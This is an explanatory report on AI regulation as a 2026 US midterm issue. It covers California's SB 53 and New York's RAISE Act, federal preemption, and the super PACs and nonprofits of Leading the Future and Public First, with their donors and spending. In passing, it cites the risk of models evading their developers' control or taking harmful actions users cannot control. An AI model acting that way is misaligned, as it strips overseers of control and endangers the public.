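# AI as a Political Issue in the United States: Public Opinion and the Industry's Election Spending

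## What the dispute is about and how American election money works

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an issue in American election campaigns between 2023 and the midterm elections of November 2026, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Until then, AI regulation had mostly concerned specialists. By 2026 candidates were answering questions about data centres, jobs and the safety of the most capable systems, and some faced advertising that AI companies or their investors had paid for. Two networks of political committees were especially prominent. Leading the Future, which industry investors and executives launched in August 2025, favours light national rules. Its rival, Public First, which has backing from the AI company Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks put $50.7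 million into the 2026 primaries, the elections in which each party picks its candidates.

### Who may write rules for AI companies

The dispute concerns the few companies that build "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems of their time. People disagree over whether these companies should face binding safety rules or manage the dangers largely by themselves, and over whether individual states may write such rules or only Congress. The second question matters in practice because Congress has moved slowly. In July 2026, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (WYSU, 2026), a National Public Radio report, described federal AI legislation as stalled, although both parties wanted to do something. By then, California and New York had already acted.

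California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a first frontier-AI bill, in 2024 and then convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the replacement, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

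A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing the risk that its models cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. It may not punish employees in safety roles for reporting serious dangers, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the publishing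 and reporting duties, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model has to meet before release. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for hiding, misdescribing or ignoring them. California has since gone a little further with a second law, SB 813, which creates a framework for outside experts to assess AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

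Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, and requirement that companies publish a plan and follow it. New York is stricter about incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours, and about repeat violations, which carry penalties of up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that includes their major owners before they operate a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of the office that oversees them.

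Both laws could lose their force through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also preempts local rules, voiding any that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If San Diego wrote its own incident-reporting rule for these companies, the rule would be void, and the companies would answer only to the state. The industry wants federal law to override state rules in the same way.

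Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. It could set a federal standard as strict as California's, set a weaker one, or bar states from acting without setting any standard. A person can therefore favour national rules and still oppose a particular preemption bill. One bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether anyone other than Congress can override state laws is also disputed. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but EPIC, a privacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that neither a president nor an agency has the power to erase them.

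### Campaigns, super PACs and nonprofits

A candidate's own campaign faces tight limits on contributions. In 2025–26 an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, counting the primary and general election separately, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. The campaign decides how to spend the money and reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

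A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It can take money from individuals, companies and unions, though the FEC's *Campaign Terminology* lists some exceptions, including foreign nationals and federal contractors. It spends this money on independent expenditures, such as advertising and canvassing, that urge voters to support or oppose a named candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that the committee and the candidate may not communicate about certain matters of strategy and timing. A super PAC may still repeat a message it finds on a candidate's website.

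A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some political work alongside its other activities. It usually does not have to name its donors. It can run advertisements about an issue and give money to a super PAC.

Super PACs' unlimited spending rests on two court rulings from 2010; Congress never voted to create these groups. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court held that companies and unions may spend their own funds on independent expenditures. The majority reasoned that spending outside a candidate's control does not corrupt in the way a gift to the candidate might, so the government lacks a good enough reason to restrict this political speech. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court concluded that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither does giving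 money to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The FEC read that ruling as removing the limits on individuals' gifts to such groups. That summer, its advisory opinion *AO 2010-11* (2010) extended the same freedom to companies and unions.

Critics of the rulings think that the spending is often not really independent of candidates, and that a candidate will know which donors to thank. Defenders see the unlimited gifts as free speech, with disclosure as the safeguard. How well disclosure works therefore matters to both sides.

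Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than their donors. A super PAC that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a race must report it within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before the vote the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Donors who have given more than $200 in a year appear only in the committee's regular reports, which it files monthly or quarterly, with an extra one shortly before an election. That extra report covers donations only up to 20 days before the vote, so voters learn about later gifts after they have voted. Some groups form late to take advantage of this delay. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* describes committees that registered weeks before a primary, spent freely on the race and did not have to file their first donor reports until it was over.

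### The route of one dollar

An investor who wants a congressional candidate to lose, but doesn't want to be publicly named, can give money to a 501(c)(4) group. The public sees nothing when she makes the gift, and the group's tax return eventually shows how much it raised but not who gave it. Donors can choose to announce their gifts, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections.

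The nonprofit then gives the investor's dollar to a super PAC, which lists the gift in its next regular report under the nonprofit's name. If she had given directly, her own name would appear in the report. Much of the AI money is given directly and is therefore visible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a known funder of Leading the Future, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First's side. Giving through a nonprofit can hide the source of very large sums. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times finding that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit that was only weeks old and whose donors were not public. Federal law forbids giving in someone else's name, so a nonprofit that merely passes money along may be breaking it. The watchdog group CREW alleged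 this about a nonprofit in Alaska's 2026 Senate race in *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme*.

When a super PAC buys a television advertisement against a candidate, the public can look up within a day or two how much it spent, whom it targeted and which company it paid. The advertisement must name the super PAC, but viewers may learn little from the name. For example, AI does not appear in the names of the committees that Leading the Future works through ("Think Big" and "American Mission") or those that Public First works through ("Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values").

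FEC records may not even show who ultimately received a payment. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for disclosure, complained to the FEC about Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million between them that year, to two Delaware companies that had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, the records do not name the firms that made the advertisements. The Center guesses in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that those firms wanted to avoid being seen working against AI regulation. The FEC would have to decide whether the payments broke its rules.

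### Why primaries in safe seats are cheap

A safe seat is one that a single party is almost certain to win, so its primary usually decides who holds it. For example, the winner of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, can expect to go to Congress.

Far fewer people vote in a primary than in November. If 300,000 people vote in a safe district's general election and 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary, an outside group with $3 million can spend $10 per voter in November or $50 per voter in the primary. When several candidates split the primary vote, a shift of 2,000 or 3,000 voters can change the winner. Advertising is probably also more persuasive in primaries. In November most people vote for their usual party regardless of the advertisements, but primary candidates share a party, agree on most things and are often unknown to voters. Because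 the seat is safe, the winner may keep it for decades.

The cryptocurrency industry's spending gives some idea of what a race costs. Its super PAC network, Fairshake, was the model for the AI committees. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $30.8 million of crypto money behind winners in 11 contested primaries, or about $2.8 million per race. In the four competitive general elections White counts, the industry spent roughly $72 million, or $18 million per race. The comparison is rough because both groups mix House and Senate races, and one Ohio Senate contest accounts for much of the larger sum.

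Outside groups also give modest sums to candidates in safe seats who are going to win anyway. This earns goodwill from a future lawmaker and, as White points out, improves the group's record of backing winners. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of influence over voters. Spending against a candidate can also influence politicians outside the district, who may see it as a warning against opposing the industry.

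The price advantage shrinks when another group spends on the opposing side. In the 2026 primary for New York's 12th district, the two AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Price also only partly explains the networks' choice of races. By late October 2026, the AI committees had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, which the observers Sledge interviewed attributed to public hostility towards AI.

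### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier-AI law.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws on the 11th, and Hochul signs the RAISE Act on the 19th.
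- February 2026: Anthropic announces its $20 million gift to Public First Action.
- 23 June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, a result that Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, considers a possible turning point for the industry.

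## The case for light national rules and the committees that fund it

The investors and companies behind the largest AI committees want Congress to write one set of rules for AI and to stop the states from writing their own. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes their argument that fifty different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who lead Leading the Future, base their case on economic growth and national security. In a January 2026 statement to the news outlet NOTUS, they warned lawmakers against "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind" and offered to help candidates who understood the stakes.

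The companies have made similar arguments themselves. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government instead. Meta complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in a statement to Quartz. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm often called a16z, speaks mainly for the start-ups it invests in, which it calls "Little Tech". In public, these supporters ask for a national framework rather than no law at all. NOTUS regards the phrase "national framework" as an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

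### Fifty sets of rules and the small firm

Suppose a company with ten employees sells software that helps employers sort job applications. One state requires a yearly test for bias, another requires a notice to every applicant, and a third requires the company to register. The company can pay lawyers to follow all three laws, apply the strictest rule everywhere, or stop selling in some states. A large company faces the same choice, but understanding a statute costs both companies about as much, so the large one spends a far smaller share of its income. Meta told the trade publication CIO Dive that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025.

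The number of bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law and many deal with narrow matters such as faked images. More importantly, the frontier-AI laws in California and New York barely affect small firms, because they apply only to developers of the largest models and place their heaviest duties on companies with high revenues. The ten-person company, which probably builds its product on another company's model, has no duties under either law. The two laws are also similar.

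Supporters of a national rule can reply that other state laws, such as those on hiring or insurance, may have much lower thresholds or none. They can add that California and New York still differ on details, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, and that other states don't have to copy either state's law. This seems a reasonable argument for uniform rules on how businesses use AI. It is a weak argument against the RAISE Act, yet Leading the Future's most expensive campaign was against a co-sponsor of that law.

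### The race with China

The second argument is that American developers will lose time to compliance while Chinese developers do not, and that whichever country leads in AI will gain economic and military power. Some industry-backed candidates use similar language. Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas and a lawyer for Elon Musk, promised on his website to protect American innovation from Chinese economic espionage.

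California's law requires a large developer to produce plans and reports, but the developer does not need anyone's approval to release a model. For a company of that size, this means some extra staff and paperwork, which seems unlikely to decide a race between countries. The argument about China also depends more on how strict the rules are than on who writes them. A federal law as demanding as California's would slow a developer about as much, so someone worried about China might want light rules from both the states and Congress.

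Supporters of light national rules can reply that many state laws together matter more than any single one, and that later laws could be stricter, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have been. State legislators also answer only to their own residents and have no responsibility for national defence, so Congress may be better placed to weigh safety against the AI race. If AI progress builds on itself, even a short delay could grow into a long one. These arguments are serious, but they depend on the size of the delay, and Moffatt, Vlasto and Meta assert the danger in their statements without estimating it.

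### What existing law covers

Supporters also argue that most of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer program made the decision, and so does a fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative. Andreessen Horowitz therefore wants the government to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. An October 2026 lawsuit gives this argument some support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and modeled their suit on an earlier case between New Mexico and Meta.

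But a lawsuit of this kind usually comes after the harm, and somebody has to prove what caused it. That may work well enough for a misleading product, but it works badly for the events that California's law calls catastrophes, where the damages might exceed what the company could pay. Officials also cannot act on a danger they do not know about, and the incident reports under the new state laws help to inform them.

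A defender of existing law would say that the risk of a large judgment makes companies careful. Legislators who write detailed rules before anyone knows which dangers are real may also require the wrong precautions. Both points are fair, but they support relying on existing law only if people can still sue. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, describes the network's goal as federal rules that would override stronger state rules on matters including consumer protection and liability. Preemption that broad could remove the kind of law that the attorneys general are using against OpenAI. A narrower bill that overrode only statutes written specifically for AI would avoid this problem by leaving more general laws in place.

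Much of the disagreement is about whether a federal standard would accompany the override of state AI laws. Congress rejected limits on those laws twice in 2025, with opposition from both parties, according to NOTUS. Hashim and Irwin, who are critical of the network, write that it backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard. That policy would mean light regulation without much of a national rule.

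### What Fairshake did in 2024

The committees took their method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) drew the comparison within days of Leading the Future's launch, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) said AI donors were drawing on crypto's success in 2024. The two efforts also share people and money. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's main funders, along with the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, and Vlasto advised Fairshake before helping lead the AI network.

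Fairshake and two affiliated super PACs, one for each party, spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Sledge describes the model as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favoured unwelcome regulation, and giving generously to allies or possible allies in both parties. The fund's size mattered even before Fairshake spent the money, because members of Congress could read about it and wonder where it would go.

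Most of the candidates the crypto industry supported were allies or potential allies. For example, Fairshake's network spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Supporting Democrats made it harder for their party to treat crypto as a Republican cause and meant the industry would have allies whichever party won.

The network spent heavily against a few opponents. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running in California's Senate primary, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Both lost, but it is not clear that Fairshake's money caused either defeat. Porter faced a better-funded Democrat, and Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump won by 11 points.

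The warning could work anyway. Suppose a congresswoman thinks that sponsoring a strict bill carries a one-in-five chance of bringing $10 million of advertising against her. If the bill matters only moderately to her, she may leave it to somebody else, even if she is not certain that the advertising would defeat her. One well-publicised campaign can deter many politicians who never become targets, which is much cheaper than opposing each of them.

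### Advertisements about something else

Fairshake's advertisements mostly didn't mention cryptocurrency. The ads against Porter, for instance, attacked her over campaign donations. Few people chose a senator based on crypto policy, so an advertising firm trying to sway voters had little reason to bring it up.

The AI committees have done much the same. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", the movement around President Trump. In Texas, another advertisement praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the AI groups were running advertisements there, including one for Gober, that did not mention AI. It named American Mission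 as the biggest AI-related spender in the state as of mid-March.

Lobbies commonly use whichever message works, but a donor to Leading the Future could end up paying for praise of Trump's supporters in one state and praise of his opponents in another. Voters who saw only their own state's advertisement could not have known that AI policy was the reason for it, so a win by one of these candidates is poor evidence that voters agreed with the industry about regulation.

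### The parts of Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its lead committee, a super PAC with an address in Henderson, Nevada. The committee collects large gifts and passes them to other groups. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed that the committee had made no independent expenditures of its own by early June 2026.

Two super PACs, Think Big in Democratic contests and American Mission in Republican ones, do most of the spending on candidates. The lead committee gave each of them $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. It gave each $10 million more between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The total is $40 million, half to each group.

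The division lets a committee that works only in Democratic primaries present itself as a Democratic group and advertise under its own name rather than that of the committee funding its Republican counterpart. The leadership is also split by party, since Moffatt is a Republican strategist and Vlasto is a Democratic one.

Like Fairshake, the network supported candidates from both parties. Although its transfers were divided evenly, it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, by Citation Needed's count. It spent another $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

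A third super PAC, Building the Future, joined the network late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres, and began advertising in mid-October. According to Transformer, it had spent $2.51 million by 1 December, all of it supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The committee had reported no donations up to the end of September, so voters saw its early advertisements before any donor appeared in its regular reports.

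The network's 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and organises supporters. According to NOTUS, such a group can run advertisements that criticise a named candidate's record on AI, and can generally treat them as issue advertising if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". For example, an advertisement could tell viewers that they would lose jobs under a congressman's bill and ask them to phone his office. Viewers might well take this as a reason to vote against him, but the nonprofit could still keep its donors private.

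Some of the nonprofit's income appears in public filings because it came from the lead committee. NOTUS reported that the first gift was $5 million, but Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists only $500,000. The super PACs' filings do not show any other income the nonprofit had that year.

### Who gave, and what OpenAI gave

Nearly all of the visible money came from two sources. The first is Andreessen Horowitz, whose company A16Z Capital Management gave the lead committee $25 million on 22 August 2025. Leading the Future's next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows another $25 million on 11 February 2026. The reports attribute half of each gift to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, for a total of $25 million each.

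The filings list the company's gift and then the founders' shares of the same money, so adding up every line gives $100 million when the true figure is $50 million. Calling the gifts purely personal, as NOTUS did with the first one, is a little misleading because the payment came from the firm's company.

The second source is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. They gave $12.5 million each on 12 September 2025. Smaller donors included the AI search company Perplexity, which gave the lead committee $100,000. The investor Ron Conway's firm gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to the investor Joe Lonsdale gave American Mission $250,000.

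Neither report lists OpenAI as a donor. Its name appears because the form includes each donor's employer, which probably explains some of the confusion. Moore's summary of the launch named OpenAI among the contributors, and Citation Needed credits an AI company with $25 million, a figure that matches the Brockmans' gifts. Brockman has described the donation as personal. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that no outside political group spoke for it or represented its views.

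OpenAI was nevertheless closer to the network than the list of donors suggests. According to Hashim and Irwin, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found Leading the Future with Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman was also one of the network's largest donors, and OpenAI had asked for much the same policy as the network. The public record does not show that OpenAI itself funded the network, but the filings cannot rule out a company gift to Build American AI, because the nonprofit does not name its donors.

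Some OpenAI employees saw Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Leading the Future had said the couple would give another $25 million in early 2026, but they did not. In a June message to staff, Brockman wrote that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

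Conway also regretted giving the network any money, according to an October 2026 report cited by Hashim and Irwin. He had already broken with Fairshake in 2024 over its campaign against Brown. A fund that gives to both parties needs donors who can tolerate its choices in each, and Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of losing some of those donors through partisan moves.

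### What the network announced, raised and spent

The network has announced much larger totals than its super PACs have reported to the Federal Election Commission. News reports often repeated the announced figures as money raised. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) put the effort at $100 million at its launch in August 2025. By then the lead committee had received $25.1 million. NOTUS, citing the committee, reported $125 million in January, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported an announced total of more than $140 million in April.

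| Date of announcement | Total the network announced or news reports gave | Gifts in the super PACs' filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | $25.1 million by the launch |
| January 2026 | $125 million | about $50.8 million to 31 December 2025 |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | about $75.9 million to 31 March 2026 |

The filed figures count each gift once and leave out bank interest. Citation Needed gives a higher combined total of $80.8 million, apparently because it counts $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the lead committee and again when the committee passed it to Think Big.

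Gifts to nonprofits, which do not appear in these filings, and pledges that donors had not yet paid could explain the difference between the announced and filed totals. The January figures suggest that both played a part. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in the super PACs. If the network's claim was right, about $20 million was held elsewhere, most likely in nonprofits.

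That still leaves a $55 million gap between the $125 million "raised" and the $70 million in cash. The super PACs had spent only about $1.4 million by then. Unless the nonprofits had spent more than $50 million in their first few months, which seems unlikely, a good part of the $125 million was money donors had promised but not yet paid. The Brockmans' second $25 million may have been one such promise, but the network has not published a breakdown of the total.

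New money largely stopped after the first quarter of 2026. The lead committee still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to its two party arms. According to Hashim and Irwin, it reported no new donations between July and September.

Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending at $28.4 million by the middle of October. Citation Needed's later count is $37.6 million, in 243 independent expenditures across 50 races. That is about half of the $75.9 million in filed gifts and little more than a quarter of the $140 million announced. The $37.6 million is the figure to use for what the network spent for and against candidates. It leaves out consultants, polling and whatever Build American AI spent on issue campaigns, so the network's whole political effort cost more.

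Under the Fairshake model, announcements that exaggerate the fund are useful in themselves, at least until people check the filings. A politician deciding in January whether to sponsor a bill had to consider what the network might spend, and $125 million was more alarming than $50.8 million.

### Meta's committees and the states

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up its own super PACs for state elections. It launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 to support candidates in several states. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads it, and consulting firms from both parties work on it. A second committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, covers that state. Meta had put $65 million into the two committees by February 2026, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026).

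This money came from Meta itself rather than its executives, and it is almost as much as Leading the Future's super PACs had reported receiving from all their donors combined.

Meta focuses on the states because preemption failed in Congress. As long as states can regulate AI, a company that dislikes state laws has reason to care who sits in the legislature in Sacramento or Austin. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said that state lawmakers were "uniquely positioned" to keep America ahead in technology. This is in tension with the claim that AI rules belong in Washington, but it makes sense as a strategy. Leading the Future tries to elect a Congress that will override state laws, while Meta tries to elect state legislators who will not pass them, though Leading the Future has said that it would also work in state races.

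State races usually cost less than races for Congress, so $65 million could fund a lot of campaigning in them. Meta seems to have spent little of it early on. The only available count, from the anonymous online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), shows $1.9 million of independent expenditures by Meta up to 22 June. That figure may well be too low, because committees active in state elections generally report to state authorities, each with its own forms and deadlines, and a tracker can easily miss some filings.

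## The case for stronger safeguards and the committees that fund it

The rival network's backers think AI is more dangerous than Leading the Future's supporters do, and they doubt that companies will contain the danger by themselves. Anthropic (2026) described two kinds of risk when it announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026. The first is misuse: some people already use AI models to automate cyberattacks, and others might one day use them to make weapons. The second is that powerful systems may take harmful actions that their users never intended and cannot control.

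Anthropic listed four policies the nonprofit would promote. Developers of the most powerful models should tell the public more about how they manage risk. Congress should pass a strong federal framework and leave state laws alone until it does. The government should restrict exports of AI chips to rival countries. It should also regulate AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Anthropic sees as the nearest serious dangers.

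### Why companies might not do enough unaided

Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same month. One spends ten weeks testing whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, while the other releases its model immediately and signs up the customers. The first company bears the whole cost of its caution, but most of the people it protects will never pay it anything, so next time it may test for only five weeks. If a law requires both to test, neither loses business by doing so.

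In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, as evidence for stronger safeguards. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders, who could then fix the flaws before criminals exploited them. Opponents of stronger safeguards can point out that Anthropic handled the danger without a law requiring it to, while supporters can respond that a competitor could have sold a similar model to anyone.

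By then Anthropic was also asking for more than it had in February. It now called transparency alone "insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules, and eventually slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. The California and New York laws don't require government approval before a release. Supporters of light rules often warn that modest state laws will lead to stricter ones, and Anthropic's proposal gives them some grounds for that warning. Delaying a developer's best model by six months would cost the company far more than California's reporting duties do.

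### State laws, and candidates who support them

Public First's nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It could therefore accept a strong enough federal law that overrode California's. Until Congress passes such a law, state laws are the only binding rules written for frontier developers, and a bill that removed them without a replacement would leave none.

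David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, criticized this strategy more harshly, accusing Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", as quoted by 404 Media. "Woke" does not describe SB 53 very well, since the law concerns catastrophes. But Sacks has a point about regulating through the states. A developer is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and manage its models differently elsewhere, so a state law can affect people who had no vote in that state. The usual answer is that Congress can replace the state rules whenever it agrees on rules of its own.

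The network also wants to protect politicians who support such rules, so Public First has responded to the Fairshake model by promising its own money to candidates whom the industry attacks. Brad Carson, one of its founders, said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A congresswoman who fears $10 million of hostile advertising has less reason to drop her bill if she expects $8 million of friendly advertising in response. The promise may work even if the network never has to spend the money, as long as she believes the money exists.

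### The founders and the committees

Carson and Chris Stewart, both former House members, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future launched. According to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies, their purpose is to counter the industry's $100 million campaign and support candidates who favour safeguards.

Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, has also been Under Secretary of the Army and president of the University of Tulsa. ARI's *Team* lists him as co-founder and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. Stewart is a Utah Republican. In October 2025 he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). His position may help the network approach Republicans who would distrust a group of Democrats and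 AI researchers.

The network has four parts. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and Public First is a super PAC that works with both parties. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans.

Like Leading the Future, Public First Action's network includes both a nonprofit and super PACs. Public First Action, the nonprofit, collects gifts from mostly unnamed donors and passes some of the money to the super PACs, whereas Leading the Future's super PAC collects large gifts from named donors and passes some of the money to a nonprofit.

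### What Anthropic gave, and on what conditions

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts, which it announced on 12 February and 21 July 2026. In the July announcement, it said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and that the nonprofit could not use them to influence federal, state or local elections.

The company had not mentioned this condition in February, when it wrote that the nonprofit would support public education and promote safeguards. Many reporters assumed that the money would pay for campaigning, and Bloomberg Government titled its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

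The restriction became public in April, after Transformer asked whether Anthropic's gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports a company spokesperson's reply that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. The July statement also covers state and local elections.

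The confusion probably helped Public First. For two months, politicians and other donors could believe that one of the world's richest AI companies was funding the group's campaigns and might fund many more. Transformer points out that neither the company nor the nonprofit corrected this impression. Leading the Future benefited similarly by announcing totals well above what its super PACs had received.

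Anthropic's executives and staff can fund campaigns with their own money. In May, Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A separate committee, AnthroPAC, can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and each can give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

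| Giver | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Dario Amodei, May 2026 | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Other Anthropic employees, by late June 2026 | Public First's super PACs | About $2.2 million | Yes |
| Anthropic employees, from April 2026 | AnthroPAC | Up to $5,000 each per year | Yes |

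The fourth row comes from Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's filings. It lists these gifts and Amodei's under "Anthropic PBC", although they came from six individuals. The largest after Amodei's was $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a researcher. Reports of OpenAI's role in Leading the Future also confuse donors with their employer, and the same rule should apply to both companies. Neither company appears in the filings as a donor to the super PACs, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, openly funds the nonprofit at the centre of a network.

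### Who paid for the super PACs

If Public First Action honoured Anthropic's condition, other donors paid for the network's campaigns, and the filings only partly show who they were. By the end of March 2026, the nonprofit had passed about $5.5 million to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concludes that this money must have come from undisclosed donors.

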